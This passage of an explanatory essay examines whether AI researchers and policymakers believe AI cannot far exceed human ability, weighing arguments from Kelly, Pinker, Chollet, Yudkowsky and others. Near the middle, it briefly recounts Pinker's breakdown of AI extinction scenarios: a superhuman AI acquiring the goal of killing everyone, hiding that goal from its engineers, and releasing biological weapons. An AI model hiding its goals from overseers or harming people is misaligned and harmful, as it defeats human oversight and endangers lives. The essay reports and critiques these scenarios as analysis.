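# Do AI researchers and policymakers believe that AI cannot be much more capable than humans?

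## What the claim says and which views are mistaken for it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AI as a target for the coming decade, and researchers, officials and essayists disagree about what would follow it. Some expect machines to far surpass people soon, while others expect this much later or think it would matter less than it sounds. A few public essays argue that the best people are already close to the limit of what any mind can do.

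The ceiling claim is that no machine can be much more capable than the best humans, or than trained humans with simple tools. Writers who warn about superintelligence often treat it as a common error, while others suspect that few serious people hold it. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because people have many reasons for doubting that superintelligence will arrive, and listeners tend to mistake all of them for the ceiling claim.

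### Superintelligence and human-level AI

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields range from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. A chess program therefore doesn't qualify, however well it plays, and neither does a machine that merely beats the average person at everything. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it runs on a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, because they are not intellects and they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, Bostrom pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific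 community.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the third chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists three ways an intellect could exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and suits tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do, much as people do work that other animals cannot.

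The ceiling claim seems most plausible when it is about the quality of AI's thinking, and less plausible when it is about speed. A machine that thought as well as a first-rate scientist, but a thousand times faster, would do a thousand years of thinking in one year. Hardware seems to allow this, since electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, according to the same summary. So someone who says that AI will only ever match a clever human, but will think quickly and run in millions of copies, already accepts much of what Bostrom meant.

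Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as a skilled person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives other definitions, including doing most human professions as well as a typical human, doing most economically valuable work, and carrying out new scientific research at expert level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the median person as its standard for AGI. By that standard, a machine could be well above "human level" and still be no better than a good specialist, so the ceiling claim must compare AI with the best humans.

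The same group sets a very high bar for superintelligence. It would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A reader could doubt that such a machine will ever exist and still accept that one that meets Bostrom's definition might.

### Four claims that sound alike

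The ceiling claim, that AI cannot be much more capable than humans, applies to every machine anyone could ever build. Three weaker claims are often mistaken for it.

The low-returns claim is that intelligence may keep rising but each gain will change the world less than the last. A reader of *The Three AI Pills* (2026), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, suggested that intelligence might resemble roundness, which can always increase but soon stops making a difference, just as practical calculations need only the first few digits of pi. The no-explosion claim is that AI will not improve itself in a rapidly accelerating loop. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI may speed up research beyond what human scientists manage, yet still run into bottlenecks and ever harder problems.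 The no-method claim is that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or that current methods will not lead to it. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that "we have no idea" how to make today's systems powerful enough to build cutting-edge new ones on their own.

None of these implies a ceiling on ability. The low-returns claim concerns the effect of ability, which can level off while ability itself keeps rising without limit. If the effect grew only as the logarithm of ability, a machine a million times more able than a person could still exist, but it would achieve far less than a million times as much. The two claims become hard to separate if someone measures ability purely by results, because a machine that thinks far better but achieves hardly more then counts as hardly more capable. It therefore helps to check which measure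 each author uses.

The no-explosion claim concerns the pace of improvement, and slow improvement can still add up to a large one. Another of Mowshowitz's readers gave an example in a reply to the copy of *The Three AI Pills* on the forum LessWrong. Suppose that computing power grows exponentially, C = C₀e^(gt), and that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, I = k log C. Then I = k log C₀ + kgt, so intelligence grows linearly, without exploding or levelling off. The same reader expected human-level AI in some years and superintelligence quite a few years after that. Another reader disputed the logarithmic law, but the example only has to be possible to show that the no-explosion claim does not entail that AI cannot be much more capable than humans.

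Diminishing returns can produce a limit, but they don't always. If each round of improvement adds half as much as the round before, gains of 8, 4, 2 and so on approach a total of 16 and never pass it. If the gains shrink more slowly, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number. Where there is a limit, it depends on the size of the first gain and how quickly the gains shrink, so placing it near the human level requires a separate reason.

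The no-method claim describes what people know at a given time. In 1890 nobody knew how to build a powered aeroplane that could carry a person on a controlled flight, but nobody could infer from this whether such a machine was possible.

The ceiling claim implies some of the views that are mistaken for it, although they don't imply the ceiling claim. If AI cannot be much more capable than humans, self-improvement cannot take it far past them, and nobody can know how to build superintelligence because there is no way to build it. People who believe in the ceiling will therefore tend to say many of the same things as other sceptics. This probably explains much of the confusion, because listeners who hear those things can mistake other sceptics for believers in the ceiling.

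### Two slips in reasoning

One argument for the ceiling claim is that intelligence must have some upper bound, so humans are near it. Mowshowitz calls this a common confusion. The premise is true, and Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and the maximum information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. But a limit can be real and still be far above human ability, as the speed of light is far above a sprinter's speed.

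There is even a mathematical version of the upper bound. The Legg–Hutter score, which two of the Google DeepMind authors devised, rates an agent by its average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward on it. Intelligence has a maximum on this measure, which an idealised agent called AIXI achieves. No computer can run AIXI, though better and better machines could approximate it. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and the theory does not imply that people are near the top of the scale.

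Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted. They point out that engineers can copy a program together with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and let many copies share their experience, none of which is possible with a brain. They add that diminishing returns on computing power might still determine how far AI gets. They have a professional interest in the subject, and their reasons support their judgement better for the speed and number of AI systems than for their quality.

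Another mistake is to conclude that AI would not be far more capable than humans because it would not be omnipotent. In a conversation Mowshowitz sketches, one person says that a superintelligence would soon outdo everyone, and another replies that it would not be all-knowing or all-powerful and concludes that it would be a more or less normal technology. *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, an earlier issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, also describes an error that starts from the limits a superintelligent entity would have. The conclusion follows only if nothing lies between the best humans and omnipotence, which few people would defend if asked directly.

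In the same passage, Genewein and colleagues reject both the idea that a superintelligence would be omnipotent and the idea that AI will plateau at human level. A superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments it could not simulate, and building things would still take time and energy. These general limits do not settle whether it could achieve particular feats, such as curing ageing or restoring the pre-industrial climate, and people often misjudge which feats are possible. For example, Mowshowitz quotes a post which held that no quality of AI output could turn lead into gold, but physicists turned lead into gold in 2025, at a prohibitive cost.

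Some people make this mistake sincerely. One LessWrong reader was convinced for a year and a half that "super-persuasion" could not exist, because they took the word to mean ordinary talk that magically produces agreement. They changed their mind when a friend explained that the term also covered deception, bribery and blackmail.

The opposite mistake is to think that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee complains that some people make it. A commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes accuses AI safety writers of switching between a modest meaning of "superintelligence" and a godlike one. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but calls it rare.

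Neither mistake refutes the ceiling claim, but both show that it needs evidence of how close people are to the limit. Some authors try to provide that evidence. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already near the limit at certain tasks.

### Mowshowitz's accusation

*The Three AI Pills* (August 2026) sorts people by which AI capabilities they take seriously. The "AI pilled" accept what AI can already do. The "AGI pilled" also accept that it will do much more, including most digital work. The "ASI pilled" (for artificial superintelligence) expect it to do approximately everything better than people within their natural lifetimes. Mowshowitz asserts that the laboratories and a large percentage of their employees are ASI pilled, while most economists and most people in policy and government are only AI pilled.

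Mowshowitz says that what he calls "Intelligence Denialism" is "usually" the central reason why people who expect human-level AI do not expect superintelligence. He uses the term for two views. The low-returns claim is that being smarter achieves little, however smart one gets. The ceiling claim is that minds "cap out" at about the level of a smart human. Mowshowitz acknowledges that he is combining the two, remarking that more intelligence is either impossible or unhelpful "depending on how you frame it". But the number of people counted as believers depends heavily on whether both views go under one name.

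Mowshowitz's evidence consists mainly of social media posts. For instance, when someone asks whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway from San Francisco to Los Angeles built within ten years for under $50 billion, the policy writer Dean W. Ball answers "No". Ball's answer expresses doubt about what persuasion could achieve with California's government and doesn't imply a general limit on minds. Mowshowitz cites no survey and names no official or laboratory employee who says that intelligence stops near the human level. His "usually" is an impression he has formed from reading these arguments every week.

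His own scheme also weakens the charge against policymakers. If most of them have accepted only present-day AI, they do not yet expect human-level AI and may never have considered how far AI could go beyond it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives some support for this. It quotes testimony to the US Congress by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who said that policy conversations often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy. People who think of AGI that way doubt that it is coming, but they may have no opinion about whether AI could become much more capable than humans.

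Mowshowitz grants that it is coherent to think current techniques and resources will not produce superintelligence and that capabilities will probably level off before then. He thinks this view is wrong but does not want to treat it as unreasonable, and he would give it more weight after a sustained period of clearly diminishing returns. He asks those who hold it to write down the least impressive thing they believe AI will never do. The view is a forecast about present methods, so someone can hold it without denying that superintelligence is possible.

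### A mixed camp of sceptics

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, studied texts from the debate and divided the participants into two groups. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly. "Skeptics" are an "eclectic group" who share little beyond the disbelief that AI can or will live up to such expectations. The phrase "can or will" covers both a claim about what is possible and a forecast.

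The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn appear there because Fisher and Severini read them as tying intelligence to biology. In his best-known argument, the Chinese room, Searle accepts that a program might answer questions as well as a person does and denies only that it would understand them, so the argument sets no limit on performance. The view of Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is closest to the no-method claim. She stressed the obstacles between present AI and anything like AGI, and distrusted all long-range prediction.

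The forecaster Theodore Modis objects to exponential curves, arguing that growth under competition follows an S-shape and levels off. The level at which it will settle is hard to estimate from the middle of the curve. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent; Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. The economists in the study have a different concern, that research is becoming less productive. The study cites one estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. This is relevant to how fast AI could accelerate science, but it doesn't settle how capable a machine could become.

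More recent doubters are just as varied. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published in November, breaks what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three expectations: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and so speed up its own progress; that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task; and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams sympathises with "responsible AI scepticism", which holds that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual. He thinks the strongest sceptical arguments dispute speed and scale but not direction. He counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, so even this group includes someone who thinks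 people are near the limit at some tasks.

Someone should be counted as holding the ceiling claim only if they have explicitly and sincerely said that such a limit exists. To count as evidence of what researchers and policymakers believe, the statement must also come from someone who works in a laboratory, in government or in research. An official who plans only for job losses has not made such a statement, because an official who thinks superintelligence is possible but distant could just as easily make the same plan. Sincerity matters because people in this field often speak to calm an audience. Mowshowitz suspects Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of doing this when Altman says that life will not change much after the singularity, the point at which AI progress accelerates out of control. An essayist outside these professions may have the best argument for a ceiling, and that argument deserves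 an answer, but it is not evidence of what researchers and policymakers believe.

Of the skeptics in Fisher and Severini's study, the prominent economist Daron Acemoglu comes closest to saying that AI cannot be much more capable than humans. In a 2024 passage that they quote, he writes that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance". But he is discussing tasks for which there is no good information about the desired outcome, so a model has to learn mostly from how people act. The limit he describes does not apply to a machine that learns by trial and error against a clear score, as in chess.

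## Kevin Kelly and Steven Pinker: intelligence has no single scale

Calling a machine much more capable than a human seems to assume that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Some critics reject that assumption, arguing that intelligence is a collection of different abilities that no single number sums up, so it makes little sense to speak of a mind far above the human level. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a well-known version of this argument in 2017. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a related one since 2018.

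### Kelly's five counter-claims

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly responds to a question audiences often ask him, whether computers will become so much smarter than people that humanity dies out. He finds five assumptions behind this fear, says that no evidence supports them, and answers each with a claim of his own.

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already overtaking people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
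| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AI won't either |
| Human intelligence can run on silicon | Cost will constrain attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

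Kelly's argument rests mostly on the claim that intelligence has more than one dimension. He objects to diagrams like one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which put a small animal at one end of a line and a genius at the other, as if intelligence were a single quantity like loudness. He points out that nobody has evidence for ranking animals such as parrots, octopuses and gorillas along such a line. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much less intelligent in other ways.

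Machines' abilities are just as uneven. A calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic, and a search engine stores every word on billions of web pages. Kelly expects machines to surpass people in many more ways, including kinds of thinking that don't exist in nature, but he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with physical work. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

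He expects the same of minds because he thinks engineers always face trade-offs. Improving a device in one respect makes it worse in another, so a mind that did everything would do many jobs tolerably but none of them very well, like a Swiss army knife.

Kelly's other points do not imply a limit on how capable a machine could be. He argues that a mind running on silicon will not think much like a person, because real computers have limited time and memory, and the material affects which kinds of thinking are fast enough to be useful. Kelly regards this difference as AI's main asset. He also argues that greater intelligence would bring low returns in progress, because cells grow at their own pace, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

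Kelly also asked many AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and they agreed there was none. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponentially growing effort raises ability at a steady rate. This supports only the claim that there will be no intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil still expected machines to match people by 2029.

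### Comparing minds one ability at a time

Even if Kelly is right that nobody can combine a mind's abilities into one meaningful number, we can still compare two minds one ability at a time. The table below gives invented scores for four abilities. The human column shows the best person's score for each ability, so the scores may come from four different people.

| Ability | Best human | Machine A | Machine B |
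|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 95 | 85 |
| Writing | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| Planning | 55 | 90 | 80 |
| Interpreting visual scenes | 70 | 40 | 90 |

Machine A is ahead on three abilities and far behind on one, so whether it ranks above humans overall depends on how much each ability counts. With equal weights, machine A averages about 76 and the humans about 59. If interpreting scenes counts for 70 per cent and the other abilities for 10 per cent each, machine A scores 54.5 and the humans 65.5. Kelly is right that "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning for a machine like this, because nothing determines what the weights should be.

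Machine B is ahead on all four. It scores 82.5 with equal weights and 87 with the uneven ones, and it would come out ahead of the humans with any other positive weights, because every term in its sum is larger:

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + w₄b₄ > w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + w₄h₄ whenever every bᵢ > hᵢ and every wᵢ > 0

Here b stands for the machine's scores, h for the humans' and w for the weights. Machine B is more capable than the best humans, and we can establish this without choosing a scale. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order because it orders some pairs and leaves others, such as the two machines, unordered. The size of the lead need not be a single number either. Someone could describe a machine's lead in mathematics by saying that it proves in an hour what takes the best mathematicians a month, and describe its lead in writing differently.

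Kelly could reply that there are hundreds of abilities, and that a machine is very unlikely to surpass people in every one. If a machine had a 90 per cent chance of surpassing people in each of 100 abilities, and the chances were independent, it would surpass them in all 100 with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. That makes his prediction about "no one entity" quite plausible. But the same machine would surpass people in 90 abilities on average, which would be an enormous change even if people stayed ahead in the other ten. Bostrom's definition also allows some exceptions, since it requires superiority only in *practically* every field.

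The argument from trade-offs has a similar weakness. Trade-offs apply between designs with the same resources, but machines can have far more resources than brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large AI data centre uses hundreds of megawatts, so a machine could use its resources less efficiently than a brain and still be ahead on every ability. A specialised machine may well beat a general one at its speciality, as Kelly says, but that doesn't show that a general machine can't be much more capable than people. Engineers can also combine many specialised programs in one system, similar to Kelly's description of the human mind as a society of different kinds of thinking.

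*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to physical size. It gives mock arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human, partly on the grounds that size has several dimensions and "human-level largeness" is therefore meaningless. Height and weight rank some pairs of objects differently, but a cargo ship is larger than a person on any reasonable measure. Similarly, the lack of a single scale for intelligence does not by itself show that there is a ceiling on it. The analogy is weaker on whether one machine will in fact lead on every ability, because shipbuilders know how to make something bigger in every direction at once, and it is less clear that AI developers can do the same for minds.

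### Strange intelligence

Someone can reject the single scale and still expect superhuman machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject the scale as firmly as Kelly does. They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. A researcher could list types of task, weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but another choice of tasks and weights would be about as plausible and give a very different number.

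Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence". They expect it to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. They warn against concluding too much from any single test, whether the AI fails or succeeds. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a machine can handle the variety of situations that people do.

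Their forecast is close to Kelly's. They think people will probably keep some strengths as long as machines have a different architecture from brains, and that a system with a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. Today's models are uneven in roughly this way. But a difference in architecture is a better reason to expect a different pattern of abilities than to expect some of them to stay below the human level. Machine B in the example still leads on every ability, although its pattern is also strange, with writing as its weakest ability and the humans' second strongest.

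The two philosophers also quote passages in which Bostrom places machines below, at or above a human baseline, as if on a single scale. Their criticism applies to those passages but not to his definition of superintelligence, which they also quote and which compares performance across "virtually all domains of interest".

### Whether the dimensions end near humans

Kelly's second argument for a limit is that the dimensions of temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, as far as science knows, so reason is probably finite too. He then asks what evidence anyone has that humans are not already at the limit: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He also suggests that the limits may be only a short distance beyond human intelligence.

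Kelly comes closest to the ceiling claim here, and he puts it as a question. Intelligence can have a limit that is far above the human level, just as the speed of light is a limit far above the speeds humans reach.

Kelly's essay also contains some of the evidence he asks for. His squirrels, calculators and search engines show that people are nowhere near the limit in memory or arithmetic. He offers no evidence that people are close to the limit in abilities such as scientific reasoning or judgement, and his own account of the human mind makes that seem unlikely. He describes the human mind as a very specific type of intelligence that evolved to help one species survive on this planet, and that sits in some corner of the space of possible minds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such a mind had also reached the highest possible level in physics or law, which hardly any of our ancestors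 practised.

Kelly's two arguments are also in some tension. If "smarter than humans" means nothing, then "as smart as anything can be" means nothing either, and his claim that intelligence has a ceiling is as meaningless as the view it opposes. Kelly avoids this by saying that each dimension has its own limit. But then it also makes sense to say that a machine is ahead of humans on a particular dimension. Kelly himself lists a variety of minds that he considers superior to ours in some way, including one that is like a human mind but faster and one that could create a greater mind, which could create a greater one still.

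### Pinker's argument from mechanism

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker described intelligence as a set of mechanisms, each with knowledge of how to pursue particular goals, rather than a boundless, all-purpose power. He wrote that computers might work on some human problems but not others, and might solve some that people can't, such as simulating the climate.

In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can imagine a superpower and define it by listing flight, X-ray vision, super-speed and so on, but Pinker asked what mechanism would supply such abilities. His question is fair, but if nobody can answer it yet, only the no-method claim follows. Machines already provide flight and X-ray vision, though no single machine provides everything on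 the list.

Pinker returned to the argument in September 2026, after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate on the dangers of AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and called most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous". He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

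No machine could replace observation with thought alone. But people have the same limit, so it gives no reason to expect machines to end up level with them. Some people also use the same information better than others do. Two doctors can read the same chart and only one reach the right diagnosis. A machine might also run more experiments at once than any laboratory, or read more of the results. Pinker's point is a stronger objection to omniscience, which he says doom scenarios assume, than to a machine that is much better than people at using what it knows. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish intelligence from power, make a more specific argument about how much room for improvement there is.

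Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that OpenAI's GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than its earlier language model GPT-3, that a later model will be more intelligent again, and that models will at some point exceed people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument for any particular level. Comparing the two models doesn't require a single scale, because the newer one is better at nearly everything. The claim that models will exceed people is an extrapolation. If nobody can say where progress will level off, Pinker has no reason to expect it to stop at the human level, but Alexander can't rule that out for this reason alone.

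Alexander also reviews Pinker's past forecasts. GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would not overcome such failures, and GPT-4 soon did. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". These forecasts are a reason to give less weight to his views on the pace of AI, but in neither did he claim that AI's ability must stop near the human level.

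A stronger reply is that abilities tend to rise together. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor called *g*. Alexander cites research that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He adds that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills. If abilities rise together, the earlier calculation with 100 independent abilities greatly understates the chance that one machine will lead on all of them.

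Chilson and Schwitzgebel read the animal evidence differently, and say that intellectual skills correlate poorly between species and to some extent within them. Abilities may rise together in AI models because newer models have had more data and computing power, which could improve many abilities at once even if no single quantity called intelligence exists. But the reason hardly matters to whether a machine could overtake people in every area, as long as the abilities keep rising together.

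Pinker (2026) answers Alexander at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in *Quillette* in November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the dispute, credits Pinker with calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir", which is the argument of his 2018 book. But Pinker mainly argues against the prediction that AI will kill everyone. He opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in 2030. He disputes Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance of human extinction from AI.

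Pinker divides extinction by AI into six steps. The first is the arrival of a truly superhuman AI, and later ones include its acquiring the goal of killing everyone and hiding that goal from its engineers. He calculates that for all six to have a combined probability of 30 per cent, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent, since 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30. Someone who was sure that no machine could be superhuman would not need the other five steps, because the first would have a probability of zero. Pinker may be granting the first step for the sake of argument, but he treats superhuman AI as uncertain in the calculation, not impossible.

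### Better equipment or more intelligence

A newer argument is that the "super" in superintelligence describes a machine's equipment, not a new kind of thinking. Descriptions of future machines usually mention faster processing, larger memories, freedom from fatigue, and copies that share what they learn. On this view, these advantages only give a familiar kind of thinker better resources, so "super-equipped intelligence" would be a more accurate name. The proposal is based on a theory that any intelligence deals with incomplete information, limited resources and conflicting demands in one of exactly eight ways. According to this theory, a machine could use these eight ways faster and more widely than any person, but it could never find a new one.

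This argument puts a ceiling on the kinds of thinking that are possible, but not on how well a mind can do each kind. Chess programs, for example, can beat every human player using the same six kinds of piece. Supporters of the argument can accept that super-equipped machines would outperform people at many tasks, and that their speed and reach could make them very dangerous. Bostrom would call such a machine a speed superintelligence, so the disagreement is largely about the name.

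The part of the argument that concerns ability is the claim that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner with enough time, so no machine could have an insight wholly beyond people. But following an explanation is much easier than making the discovery. In one term, students learn mathematics that took centuries to develop, and some explanations might take longer than a lifetime to follow. So machines could make all the discoveries even if people could, in principle, understand them all.

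### The claims Kelly and Pinker make

Kelly comes closer than Pinker to claiming that AI cannot be much more capable than humans. He asks whether human intelligence might already be at the maximum, and he thinks a superhuman AI is highly unlikely. But he also expects machines to exceed human thinking in many dimensions, puts the probability of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero", and says he could be wrong. He argues that superhuman abilities will be spread among many different machines. He wrote this in 2017, when AI systems were far narrower than today's language models.

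In summarizing his argument, Pinker denies that any mind could be omniscient or solve every problem by thought alone. Many people who expect superintelligence would agree. He does not set a limit near the level of the best humans.

Neither Kelly nor Pinker develops AI or makes policy. Kelly is a writer and editor. Pinker is the Johnstone Professor of Psychology at Harvard University (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*) and is known for his research on language, cognition and social relations. His expertise is relevant to questions about human intelligence, but his views are not evidence of what AI researchers or officials believe.

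## François Chollet and Ted Chiang: machines will not improve themselves without limit

Unlike Kelly and Pinker, François Chollet builds AI systems. He created Keras, a widely used software library for training neural networks, and was an engineer at Google when he published an essay in November 2017 arguing that an intelligence explosion will not happen. An intelligence explosion is runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. In the version Chollet criticises, engineers build a "seed AI" slightly better than people at general problem-solving, and it designs one improved successor after another until humans are far behind. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang raised related objections in *The New Yorker* in 2021.

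Both essays are mainly about whether this loop would run away, not about how capable machines could eventually become.

### Chollet's case in 2017

Chollet's essay was first titled *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, but he now lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a weaker claim. Nine days after the essay appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted it at length and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

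Chollet thinks that every intelligence is specialised for an environment. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. He also says that feral children, who grow up without human culture, cannot acquire language later. He concludes that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind much more intelligent, just as speeding up one conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output.

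He also argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Today's most gifted people don't have power in proportion to their IQ. Chollet infers that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart contemporary person. He writes that neither an individual person nor a future AI can build an AI more intelligent than itself, and that only a whole civilisation can.

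Finally, he points out that self-improving systems are already common. Manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots, and investors reinvest their returns. In his view, none of these systems improves at a runaway pace, because when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His main example is science, where far more people do research than a century ago. But Chollet judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, and that mathematics progresses no faster than it did in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers spend longer in training and work in narrower fields.

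This is an argument for the no-explosion claim. In the same essay, Chollet predicts that civilisation as a whole "will create superhuman AI" over a very long time, so he did not hold the ceiling claim in 2017. He came closest when he wrote that the environment puts a hard limit on how intelligent any individual can be. But his example of the prehistoric child shows that this limit rises as the environment improves. An AI also need not be limited to one human body and one conversation at a time.

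### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet cites the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. According to this theorem, no problem-solving method does better than random guessing on average over all possible problems.

Suppose, for example, that a program sees two coin flips and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T). The rule "the next flip will match the last one" is right for HHH, THH, HTT and TTT, and the opposite rule is right for the other four. Every other rule also scores four out of eight, because either heads or tails can follow each pair of flips, and any prediction matches one of them.

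The rules tie only because every sequence counts equally. If nine flips in ten match the one before, the first rule is right 90 per cent of the time and its opposite 10 per cent. Our world is more like this, since the past is usually some guide to the future. Chollet also can't use the theorem to show that humans are near the top, because every problem-solver ties when averaged over all possible problems, and a person does no better than a chimpanzee or a coin.

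Yudkowsky used a rule devised in the eighteenth century to show that some methods are more general than others in the world as it is. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next flip is heads as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is about 2/3. Someone who always gives heads a 73 per cent chance will do best with a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but badly with one that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well as possible with either coin. But its predictions don't take into account that HTHTHTHT alternates, which a person sees at once. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, and nothing in the mathematics prevents a machine from being more general than a person.

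The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including unlikely ones, so he relies on a looser principle modelled on it. No organism outcompetes all others in every habitat, because an adaptation that helps in one place is a disadvantage in another. Like Kelly, Hoel thinks minds face similar trade-offs, but he goes further and concludes that a true superintelligence is impossible.

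Few authors say this so plainly, but the mind Hoel rules out would have to excel at everything from Go to factoring enormous numbers. His principle forces a trade-off only on a mind already at the limit of what is possible, and it doesn't imply that humans have reached that limit. The trade-off did not prevent people from outdoing lizards at nearly every intellectual task. Hoel has since acknowledged that a single AI system can now do many tasks well. He expects AI to match people in general ability within his lifetime, though without the near-magical powers he associates with superintelligence.

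### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky argued only that Chollet had failed to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen. In response to Chollet's octopus example, he said that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, since they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. A mind needs some experience to adapt to a new body, but it might need three days rather than thirty years. He also thought feral children were weak evidence. Human infants have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that develop without them, but an engineer might still be able to design such a mind.

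His best point is that all humans, including the most gifted, have nearly the same kind of brain. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so his limits are poor evidence about the limits of a machine with those advantages. Someone who studied only the most gifted chimpanzees might have concluded by the same reasoning that no ape-like creature could reach the Moon. This also counts against the ceiling claim, because the differences among people don't show how far people are from any limit.

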